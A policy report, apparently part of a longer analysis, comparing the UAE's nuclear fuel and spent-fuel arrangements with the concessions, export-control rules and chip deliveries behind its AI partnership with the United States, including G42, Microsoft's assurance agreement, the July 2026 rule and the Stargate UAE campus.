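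Fabrication was the weak point, because only KEPCO Nuclear Fuel made the assemblies. Enriched uranium is much the same from any plant, but an assembly has to fit a particular type of reactor and the regulator has to approve it, so bringing in a new fabricator can take years.

ENEC began doing so in July 2025, when it signed a contract with the French company Framatome for complete assemblies from a factory in Richland, Washington. The American origin of the reactor's design helped. Framatome has made more than 6,000 assemblies for Combustion Engineering-type reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply nuclear fuel to UAE's Barakah plant*. The first assemblies for Barakah went to the plant later that year for testing, which is required before commercial use.

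South Korea remains the main source of fuel. World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (1 December 2026) reported that KEPCO Nuclear Fuel would supply fuel for another six cycles, after the twelve it had already made fuel for. A cycle is one reactor's run between refuelings, so six would run the whole plant for a little over two years.

In January 2024, ENEC invited bids for a factory in the UAE that would make fuel assemblies. The 2009 agreement allows such a factory, though the white paper had ruled one out. The factory would make the UAE less dependent on foreign fabricators, but the enriched uranium would still have to come from abroad.

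### The Russian share

Although the UAE's nuclear agreement was with the United States, about half of its enriched uranium was to come from Russia. World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply* reports that Tenex, Rosatom's export company, was to supply that share under a 15-year contract, with first deliveries due in 2014. Russia and the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in December 2012 to make the deliveries lawful. Another of the six suppliers, Uranium One, was based in Canada, but Rosatom already owned most of its shares, so two of the six answered to the Russian government.

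After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union might have sanctioned Rosatom, which would have made its uranium harder to ship, insure and pay for. OSW explains that Rosatom and its companies escaped sanctions because of their leading role in reactor exports, fuel and enrichment. Europe's dependence on Rosatom probably did more to keep Russian fuel available to the UAE than anything in the 123 agreement.

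ENEC has since found another source of uranium, though not of enrichment. In December 2023 it signed its first contract with Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom, the world's largest uranium producer. World Nuclear News' *ENEC and Kazatomprom sign commercial uranium contract* reports that the terms are confidential. To replace Tenex, ENEC would have to rely mainly on Urenco and Orano, which many other customers also want to use instead of Russian suppliers. The Framatome contract may push ENEC towards these two companies. The United States has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium since 2024, with waivers available only until the end of 2027, so the factory in Richland will need enriched uranium from elsewhere.

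### Whether a delivery has failed

Neither the World Nuclear Association nor World Nuclear News mentions a refused or missed fuel delivery in its accounts of the plant, and Barakah's output makes a serious one unlikely. The refueling routine continued even after a drone strike on the plant in May 2026. When the head of the UAE's regulator visited the following month, his briefing covered scheduled refueling outages, according to Rasheed's *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety*.

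The record is short, however, because operators first loaded fuel in early 2020. If Tenex started deliveries in 2014 as planned, enriched uranium was available years before anyone needed it, and a late shipment would hardly have mattered. The UAE has also been an easy customer, since it is rich and stayed on good terms with Washington, Paris, Moscow and Seoul. Its experience is good evidence that the market works for such a buyer, but much weaker evidence about the American duty to try, which Washington has apparently never had to act on.

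### Spent fuel

The United States promised even less about spent fuel. Article 4(5) requires it only to "consider" feasible ways to help the UAE store and dispose of that fuel, and only if the material was produced with American fuel or equipment. Fuel that Tenex enriched and KEPCO Nuclear Fuel fabricated might not qualify.

Barakah discharges roughly 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would come to about 6,000 tonnes over 60 years. The plant can keep the fuel in pools for up to 20 years, or move it to dry storage after six. A new state company is to take over the fuel after about 20 years. The UAE is working on a national repository for it while exploring a shared one with its neighbors.

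The UAE could also send its spent fuel abroad. During construction, an ENEC delegation toured a storage facility and a reprocessing center in Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Enec and Tenex renew MoU on nuclear fuel cycle management*. The UAE also has advance American consent to send spent fuel to France or Britain, but this consent is less useful than it was in 2009. The UAE must first confirm that the material will stay within Euratom, the European nuclear community, which Britain left in 2020. Britain has also closed its reprocessing plants.

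France still reprocesses foreign fuel, but French law requires the waste to go back to the country that sent the fuel. If the UAE used this service, it would have to take back the most radioactive waste and find a place to bury it.

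## What the UAE conceded for AI chips

No public document sets out what the UAE gave up for AI chips, as one article of the 2009 agreement does for nuclear technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 framework text refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested at the time that the Trump administration might not have settled the crucial terms. Most of the evidence comes from company announcements, officials' remarks and one American regulation.

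The table sorts the UAE's concessions by whether it gave up a capability, gave up a partner or accepted a rule on use. A rule on use is an end-use condition, like the promise attached to Marenda's satellite. Core42 is G42's cloud and AI infrastructure subsidiary.

| Concession | Date | Kind | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42 sells Chinese holdings and removes Chinese hardware | 2023–24 | Partner | Executives' statements |
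| G42 signs an assurance agreement with Microsoft | April 2024 | Rule on use | Summaries by the two companies |
| American companies help run the campus and use most of it | May 2025 | Rule on use | Announcements |
| Approved organizations accept the Regulated Technology Environment | May 2025 | Rule on use | Summaries by G42 and the UAE Embassy |
| G42 offers to track its chips and their use | February 2026 | Rule on use | A statement of intent |
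| G42 and Core42 become US companies | Due by April 2027 | Capability, in part | The full regulation, which leaves the term undefined |

### The break with Chinese suppliers

G42 used to own a great deal of Chinese hardware and held shares in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023, the Biden administration effectively barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the ban to both countries' links with Chinese firms.

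G42 began cutting its ties to Chinese companies at about the same time. By its own account, it sold its stakes in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and in two Chinese hardware makers that November. In December it announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave the explanation that Confino (2023) used for his title, *'We cannot work with both sides'*.

A group of American scholars visited the UAE a year later to see what had changed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published their findings in January 2025 as *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. A G42 representative told the scholars that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 to $2 billion, some of it made by Huawei, though G42 admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had seen workers removing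 Huawei equipment.

Losing an alternative supplier probably hurt the UAE more than writing off old servers. Chinese companies had been offering Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that G42 turned to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm when it looked for suppliers besides Nvidia in 2025. All three are American, so the US government could stop every sale. ENEC, by contrast, can buy enriched uranium from Russia, France or Britain.

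China could not make enough advanced chips to fully replace American supply, so the Chinese option was more useful to the UAE as a bargaining threat than as a source of hardware. Emirati officials seem to have understood this. One told the CSIS group that his government hesitated to separate further from China until Washington explained how the UAE could earn a better export status.

The break was also narrower than G42's statements suggest. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. The state-owned telecom company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on making its networks and data centers more energy-efficient. A senior strategist told the visitors that complete separation from China was "anathema"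 to Emirati policymakers.

In both cases, the UAE gave something up before an agreement with Washington required it to. The nuclear pledge later became Article 7 of the 2009 agreement, but no published AI text contains a promise to avoid Chinese suppliers. If G42 bought Huawei servers next year, it would put its American chips at risk without breaching any public commitment. When Washington eased its controls in July 2026, it obtained "no visible concessions" on the UAE's relations with China or Russia, according to Just Security.

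### The Microsoft assurances

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 gave it a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. The investment also came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft describes the contract, despite its name, as a binding framework "between two private companies". The companies consulted the US and UAE governments and members of Congress about it. The contract covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and requires the companies to check who their customers are.

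Neither Microsoft nor G42 appears to have published their contract, so its strictest terms are known only from press reports. According to reports cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centers that Microsoft operates. These terms restrict how G42 uses Microsoft's technology, so G42 would presumably be free to build a surveillance system with equipment from elsewhere.

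Another part of the deal limits G42's independence more than its conduct. Microsoft announced at the time that G42 had agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft officials told the CSIS group that American approval of chip exports would let them "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching clouds is expensive. The group doubted that the expense would stop a company as rich as G42 from switching. It pointed to the AI developer Anthropic, which uses several cloud providers, and to G42's own plan to build services that can run on different makers' chips.

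A G42 executive complained to the visitors that the cost of complying with the rules was driving customers to competitors with looser controls. He wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere.

### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

The American companies on the campus are part of the security arrangement. Al Otaiba said in May 2025 that their direct involvement would help protect the chips from diversion. Fortune (2025) reported that a proposal under discussion that month would have set aside one-fifth of the chips for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centers in the UAE. Washington seems to have been less comfortable with Emirati companies owning the chips than with housing the chips in Emirati buildings. By October it had reportedly left G42 out of its first approvals. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*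 (2025), G42 responded that it could safely "house — and own" the chips.

G42's case depended on the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 says the environment includes physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring, and separation of the regulated chips from other systems. Al Otaiba mentions validation by outside parties in addition to the audits and government oversight. No public document names the auditors, sets a schedule for their visits, or specifies a penalty for failing.

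The CSIS scholars saw G42 documents describing an early set of these controls. The controls included more than 100 measures from a catalogue kept by NIST, the American standards agency, and closer checks on customers who train frontier models. The scholars thought many of the controls looked like ordinary commercial practice, and they could not judge from a list how well G42 applied them.

In February 2026, G42 offered to go further by announcing that it intended to build a "common operating picture", a system that would show where each American chip is, who is using it and for what. The system would use cryptography to record the chips' work down to single tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. If the system worked, Washington would learn much more from it than from an annual audit.

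It is unclear how much of the system exists. In an account of talks in March, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which also covers events in July, calls the system a pilot but describes the tracking of every token as if it were already happening.

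The legal force of these safeguards has weakened. In November 2025, the US government made security and reporting requirements a condition of G42's export approvals. The July 2026 rule lets G42 receive chips without a license and attaches no such conditions, so compliance is now largely voluntary. G42 says it remains committed to "rigorous safeguards", and it has good reason to keep them while its approval is temporary.

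### What "become U.S. companies" means

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, which is 270 days from the rule's effective date by the law firm Morgan Lewis's (2026) count. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the two must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

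The rule does not define a US company, and there are at least three plausible readings:

- G42 registers in the United States. Export regulations generally treat a company organized under American law as a "U.S. person". On this reading G42 could file papers in Delaware and keep its owners, its chairman and its offices.
- G42 moves its headquarters, or acquires an American parent. The same rule approves a list of "U.S.-headquartered" AI companies, and it restricts Chinese firms according to where their ultimate parent is based.
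- Americans buy most of G42. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. The rule itself contains no such requirement.

The drafters repeatedly wrote "U.S.-headquartered" but used a different phrase for G42, perhaps to leave room to negotiate or perhaps out of carelessness.

Becoming American might not be enough to keep the approval. A note in the binding part of the rule ends it on 6 April "absent subsequent notice" from the Commerce Department's export bureau, with no exception for companies that have changed nationality. Under that wording, G42 needs the bureau to act whether or not it changes its ownership. Lawyers at Skadden read the deadline as applying only if the companies fail to become American. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues write that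 the companies' eligibility will expire in that case, though they give the date as 10 April.

G42 publicly welcomed the rule without mentioning the condition, and has so far only talked about selling shares. In mid-July 2026, Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. On 4 September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that G42 declined to comment and that nobody had made a final decision. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares, but their stakes evidently do not satisfy the condition.

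Of all the concessions, selling a majority of G42 would come closest to giving up a capability. G42 buys the chips, employs the engineers and builds the campus, and American owners could decide what it trains and for whom. The nuclear equivalent would have been selling most of ENEC. But the UAE would keep the land, the power stations and the universities, and nothing published would stop it from founding another AI company. The July rule also lets government agencies receive chips themselves. By contrast, registration in Delaware would give up very little.

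### The models the UAE still trains

No published term stops the UAE from training its own AI models of any size. A real counterpart to Article 7 might forbid the UAE to train models above a certain size on its territory, regardless of who made the chips.

The UAE had been training models for years before the AI partnership. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It scored 68.7 on the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at 67.4. The institute trained it in Amazon's cloud on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips at a time. By August 2023, G42 had built Jais, an Arabic model, with Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), using a Cerebras supercomputer in California.

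Later Emirati models have mostly been small and good for their size. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They reported that it scored 81 percent on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics contest. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored about 95 percent the month before. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that K2 Think's training data included some questions from other tests used to evaluate it, and that its makers' comparisons with rival models were skewed in its favor. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon H1R, released in January 2026 with only 7 billion parameters, scored 83 percent on the same contest.

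K2 Think runs on Cerebras chips, but its makers built it on Qwen2.5, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42's break with China had covered hardware and shareholdings, but evidently not software that anyone can download. In January 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, which uses the university's own base model.

American chips greatly increase the UAE's existing capacity to train AI models. Training the UAE's Falcon 180B model took about 7 million hours of A100 time. In November 2025, the U.S. government authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each is roughly eight times as fast as an A100 at the arithmetic used in training, so together they could in principle repeat the Falcon run in about 25 hours.

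The supply of AI specialists may limit Emirati models more than American conditions do. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. The war with Iran has made it harder to attract specialists from abroad.

### Chips the UAE could not make

A factory for advanced chips may be a better counterpart to an enrichment plant than a data center is, because whoever can make the chips no longer depends on a supplier. The UAE has no such factory, though it once owned a company that might have built one. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala invested heavily in GlobalFoundries, which has factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The UAE Embassy credits that money with helping the company become the world's third-largest chipmaker. In 2018, while Abu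 Dhabi owned all of it, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometer process because it could not justify the expense. Nvidia's A100 used that generation of manufacturing two years later. The UAE therefore lost its best route into advanced chipmaking for commercial reasons, about five years before Washington restricted chip sales to the Gulf.

A state that lacks a technology can still give up the option of developing it, but only by promising not to develop it. The UAE could not have enriched uranium in 2009, but Article 7 of its nuclear agreement was still a concession because it binds the UAE even if the country later acquires the money, the engineers and a reason to enrich.

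The UAE does not make advanced chips, but it has given up nothing by this, because it has made no known promise not to design or make them. If an Abu Dhabi company designed a competitive AI processor in 2035, it would breach no published commitment to the United States. The company would still need a manufacturer, and Washington might press that manufacturer to refuse the order. The UAE could fairly say that this was a new restriction it had never agreed to.

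### The dispute over diversion

Critics of the chip sales worry more about rental than smuggling. A Chinese developer could set up a company in a third country, rent 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for two months, train a model over the internet and download the result. An auditor who counted the chips would find them all in place. To catch the developer, someone would have to find out who really owns the company or what the chips are computing.

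Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule made it easier for Chinese users to access the chips remotely. Washington had limited such access through conditions in export licenses, and those limits lapsed once G42 no longer needed a license. The commentary also warns that the United States now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf if someone tries to steal an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

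The rule still requires every end user of the chips to be an approved entity, and companies headquartered in China still need a license wherever they operate. G42's approval does not override the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users. However, these provisions mainly address who receives a chip. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item, and a cloud customer receives only computing time. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they may need a license to train models for Chinese companies if they know the models will serve weapons programs or military intelligence. An ordinary commercial developer from China seems to fall outside that warning. The critics therefore appear to be right about the law on this point, although Just Security does not describe a case in which a Chinese firm has used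 the gap in the UAE.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that G42's tracking system could give policymakers "total transparency", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). He said that when Washington raised concerns about dealings with China, the UAE had "worked to address those concerns", and that most American partners, including Canada, prompted similar worries. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Helberg was relying on the company's good faith and on a system it had announced the day before, and G42 could withdraw both. His point about Canada is fair, though few of those partners plan a campus as large as the UAE's, at 5 gigawatts.

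Emirati officials and executives reply that the UAE has chosen a side. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba says on the embassy's page. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, has argued that export controls are a weak defense and that the United States would do better to win market share by spreading its technology responsibly, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Business Council Tech Meeting Breaks New Ground on U.S.-U.A.E. AI Acceleration Partnership*. His argument supports selling chips to the UAE but does not address who will use them.

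The CSIS scholars found no evidence against G42's claim that the data center they toured met normal American commercial standards. But they doubted that such standards, in either country, would stop a foreign state from stealing advanced models. They advised Washington to support Microsoft's projects, be wary of the UAE's larger ambitions and ask what other Emirati companies were doing about China. The July rule instead approved G42 for unlimited purchases, and Washington did not publicly ask about other Emirati companies.

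### Inspectors and suppliers

The chip checks that Al Otaiba compares to nuclear safeguards differ from them in who does the checking and what is checked.

IAEA inspectors work for an international agency that sells nothing to the UAE. They compare the operator's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the nuclear material between visits. If they find a serious discrepancy, the agency's 35-country board can report the UAE to the United Nations Security Council.

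The two governments, outside auditors and companies that have invested in the project are responsible for checking on the chips. Microsoft owns shares in G42, supplies it and is a party to the contract that sets G42's security standards. Microsoft has strong reasons to prevent a scandal, because it could lose export approvals, but weaker reasons to report a minor breach by a valuable partner. G42's own staff would run the tracking system. The governments can see more than the public can, but the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and the United States has a commercial interest in selling chips to the company.

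Computing is also harder to account for than uranium. Fuel that enters Barakah has to be in a reactor, in a pool or in storage, so inspectors can count the assemblies and notice if one is missing. An hour of computing leaves only a log entry in a system that the operator controls. Cryptographic records that G42 could not alter would therefore be a real improvement.

Supplier checks have advantages. Engineers from Microsoft or Nvidia can monitor the equipment continuously, and a new international agency would need years to understand it as well as they do. Washington can also respond to a breach by stopping the next shipment, without waiting for 35 governments to agree.

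The same freedom lets Washington relax the rules at any time. In July 2026 it dropped the license conditions on G42 without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. No single government can release the UAE from nuclear inspections this way. If a future administration stopped checking who was using the chips in Abu Dhabi, no outside body would have the right to continue.

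## What access to chips the UAE has received

Microsoft had thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in the UAE when the US and the UAE announced their AI partnership in May 2025. The partnership was to bring far more, including a share for G42. By December 2026, the US had lifted the license requirement for the main buyers. G42 had finished the first two buildings of the campus but was still preparing them for use.

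### Licenses before the partnership

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips, which already applied to China, to about 40 more countries chosen from existing lists known as country groups. The requirement covered the UAE because it was in group D:4, which lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

Companies could still apply for licenses, but the Biden administration slowed approvals while it worked on a worldwide policy, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report. Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses in those years, and it says those licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE.

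That figure measures computing power, and the number of chips was probably much lower. Fortune (2025) reported it as more than 21,000 chips, but Microsoft's total includes newer H100s and H200s, which each do about three times as much training arithmetic as an A100. If nearly all the chips were H100s or H200s, Microsoft had about 7,000.

The worldwide policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025 and sorted countries into three tiers. Combs's *UAE chip deal* lists 18 close American partners in the first tier, which the rule left largely unrestricted. The UAE was in the second tier, along with Israel, Switzerland and India. A second-tier country could generally import computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though companies could exceed the national limit by accepting security commitments.

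Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, the day the campus was unveiled, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. This removed the limit on the UAE's imports. The department kept enforcing the license requirement for countries in group D:4, however, so Emirati companies, unlike Swiss ones, still needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips.

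### Half a million chips a year

The published text of the AI partnership contains no chip numbers. According to NDTV, American officials at one point planned to approve up to 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, and later raised the figure to 500,000, with a fifth for G42. Some officials thought the United States had received too little in return for the increase, especially on China.

Fortune reported during the negotiations that the arrangement would run to 2027 and that G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 to 1.5 million H100s in that time. G42's share, a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, would come to 300,000 chips over three years, so each chip would have to match three to five H100s. Nvidia's GB300, the newest chip in the licenses that followed, matches about two and a half. The estimate therefore seems to depend on faster future chips or a longer deal.

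The US first approved much smaller amounts of chips. The table shows the approvals made public before 2026. Its last column converts Microsoft's figure by counting one GB300 as eight A100s, the ratio for training arithmetic. Microsoft may have used a different ratio.

| Approved | Recipient | Announced or reported quantity | Approximate number of GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under Biden | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | None; older chips |
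| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 7,500 |
| By October 2025 | Oracle and other American companies | Several billion dollars' worth | Not published |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 35,000 |

The American companies received licenses before G42 did. NDTV reported in October that G42 still had none, and that some Emirati officials were frustrated with the pace. The timing depended partly on money, because the UAE had agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips. On 19 November the U.S. Department of Commerce approved G42's purchase and allowed the Saudi company Humain to buy the same amount.

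The November approval let G42 buy more than three times as much computing power as Microsoft had announced for all its licenses in the country. Even so, the total approved in 2025 was well below the planned 500,000 chips a year. If the October licenses covered $3 billion of equipment, and each chip cost roughly $50,000 including its share of the server, they would have added about 60,000 chips. That would bring the year's total to about 100,000 new chips, a fifth of the yearly plan.

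### The first delivery

On 8 May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced in Washington that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced chips. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) gives no quantity, but mentions both GPUs, the processors that do the AI work, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct them. The South China Morning Post identified the GPUs as Blackwell Ultras, the type Nvidia sells together with CPUs in its GB300 systems.

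The buyer was probably G42. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reports that the ambassador referred to Washington's approval of thousands of chips in November, the month G42 was authorized. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* also links the delivery to projects of G42 and Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus.

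The shipment was a milestone for the partnership, but the UAE already had advanced Nvidia chips. Microsoft had been using H100s and H200s there since the Biden administration, and it may have received GB300s before G42 did. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported in late 2025 that GB300s for Microsoft's own data centers would arrive within months.

### How the July 2026 rule works

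The July 2026 rule changed the UAE's general export status and set separate terms for AI chips. Until then, the UAE had been in group D:4 and in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. These listings limited the use of license exceptions, which let companies export without an individual license if they meet standing conditions such as record-keeping. For example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati trade show.

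The rule moved the UAE from both groups to A:5, a favored group that includes most close US allies. A:5 countries can receive many sensitive goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). For the UAE, only recipients that the Commerce Department has approved may use the exception.

The move to A:5 would normally have freed the UAE from the chip license requirement as well, because the Commerce Department does not enforce that requirement in A:5 countries. The department kept the requirement for the UAE in two ways. For the less powerful controlled chips, it named the UAE in the regulation as a destination that requires a license. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the worldwide license requirement of January 2025, which is still in the regulations although the department does not enforce it for most countries. The department said in the Federal Register that it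 will continue to enforce this requirement in the UAE.

They then made an exception for approved entities:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 unless Washington extends it | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
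| MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI | No, but the department intends to review applications favorably | No |
| State-owned corporations and other companies | No | No |

The rule therefore did not make chips for the UAE license-free in general. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that it "does not generally ease exports" of these items. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) specifies that the easing is for the government and approved companies, though its headline could suggest that it is general. The UAE Embassy presents the A:5 designation itself as easing access to advanced technology, but access to AI chips depends on the list of approved entities.

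An unlisted Emirati company is still worse off than one in Germany, which is also in A:5. A German company can buy the same chips without a license unless its parent is Chinese. The exclusion of state-owned corporations also matters because the state owns so much of the UAE's economy. A ministry can order AI servers freely, but ENEC, the national oil company and MGX would each need a license to receive them. Morgan Lewis points out that the promise of favorable review appears only in the rule's introduction and does not authorize any shipment.

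A shipment qualifies only if the company that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the list. If Core42 ordered servers and handed them over to an unlisted bank in Dubai, it would need a license, but it apparently would not if it kept the servers and only rented computing time to the bank. An unlisted company can apply to join the list.

The Commerce Department expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, a saving it values at $950. Approved buyers benefit more from no longer having to wait for permission or stay within a licensed quantity. G42 is no longer limited to its allowance of 35,000 chips, and the rule sets no annual limit in its place. The rule also lets the UAE's armed forces buy advanced AI chips directly, without going through an American cloud company.

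That makes the Trump administration less likely to issue a general replacement for the rule it withdrew in 2025. Four days after the UAE rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to issue one, according to Morgan Lewis.

### Two buildings of a 5-gigawatt plan

The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's total capacity, in 2026.

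*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal operation. Khazna, G42's data-center company, had finished construction within the promised year but had only a few weeks left to bring the computing capacity online.

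G42 has apparently not published how many chips are in the two buildings, or whether they include the batch that arrived in May. That batch may have been put in storage or sent to another Emirati data center. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, still listed the site's computing capacity as zero on 18 November. But its latest satellite image was a year old, so the zero was an estimate, not a recent observation.

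The UAE embassy's web page on the partnership says that the first 500 megawatts of the campus will come online in 2026. SceneNow's account of the ambassador's speech gives 200 megawatts, as do Khazna's announcement and Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The 200 figure is much more credible because it matches the buildings that exist.

The embassy may have included other projects. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced a separate 200-megawatt expansion, also through Khazna, according to LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*. It was due to start opening before the end of 2026. Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman. The three figures add up to 500 megawatts, but that may be a coincidence, and the Ajman center could be part of Microsoft's expansion.

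Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, which now looks optimistic. It assumed that builders would start eight more 100-megawatt buildings from about December 2025, with some delay between them, and take a year and a half over each. But Khazna said in December 2026 that crews were only then mobilizing for the next phase. If that phase includes all eight buildings, they would not be ready before mid-2028.

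The other 4 gigawatts may not be on the same site. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Iran war had led Emirati officials to rethink the plan for a single campus of 10 square miles. Four people familiar with the matter said the project would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned", but that it kept the details under review.

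Power is another constraint. At full size, the data centers could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### What 200 megawatts can hold

When the governments unveiled the campus, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, a figure Combs quotes. That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip. The B200 itself uses about half of that, and the rest powers supporting equipment such as CPUs, network switches and cooling.

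At the same 2 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips, and Stargate UAE's full capacity would power about 500,000. The reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would therefore have filled Stargate UAE in one year and the whole campus in five.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that the first two buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or about 100,000 GB300s. The two estimates do not match exactly, since Epoch AI counts only the power used by computing equipment and Heim may have included cooling.

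By these figures, G42's first approval would have filled only about a third of the campus's first two buildings, since 35,000 GB300s at 2 kilowatts each need 70 megawatts. The number of GPUs may be higher, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the chips would need about 140 megawatts, which would still leave space. G42 or its partners needed further approvals to fill both buildings, and the July rule removed that obstacle.

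Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to match the computing power of about 2 million H100s, eight times that of the first 200 megawatts. The additional 800 megawatts would deliver about 75 percent more computing power per megawatt than the first 200, presumably because the later buildings would hold newer chips.

### Chips in the UAE and chips the UAE controls

Microsoft's data centers in the UAE add to the computing power in the country, but Microsoft decides how to use it and can serve customers elsewhere. The UAE's researchers could still rent those chips to train models, as they did with Amazon's for Falcon 180B.

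Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips for Stargate UAE, on the campus, and that OpenAI will use them. G42 would then rent the chips to OpenAI, which would decide what models to run on them until the lease ended. After that, G42 could perhaps use the chips itself.

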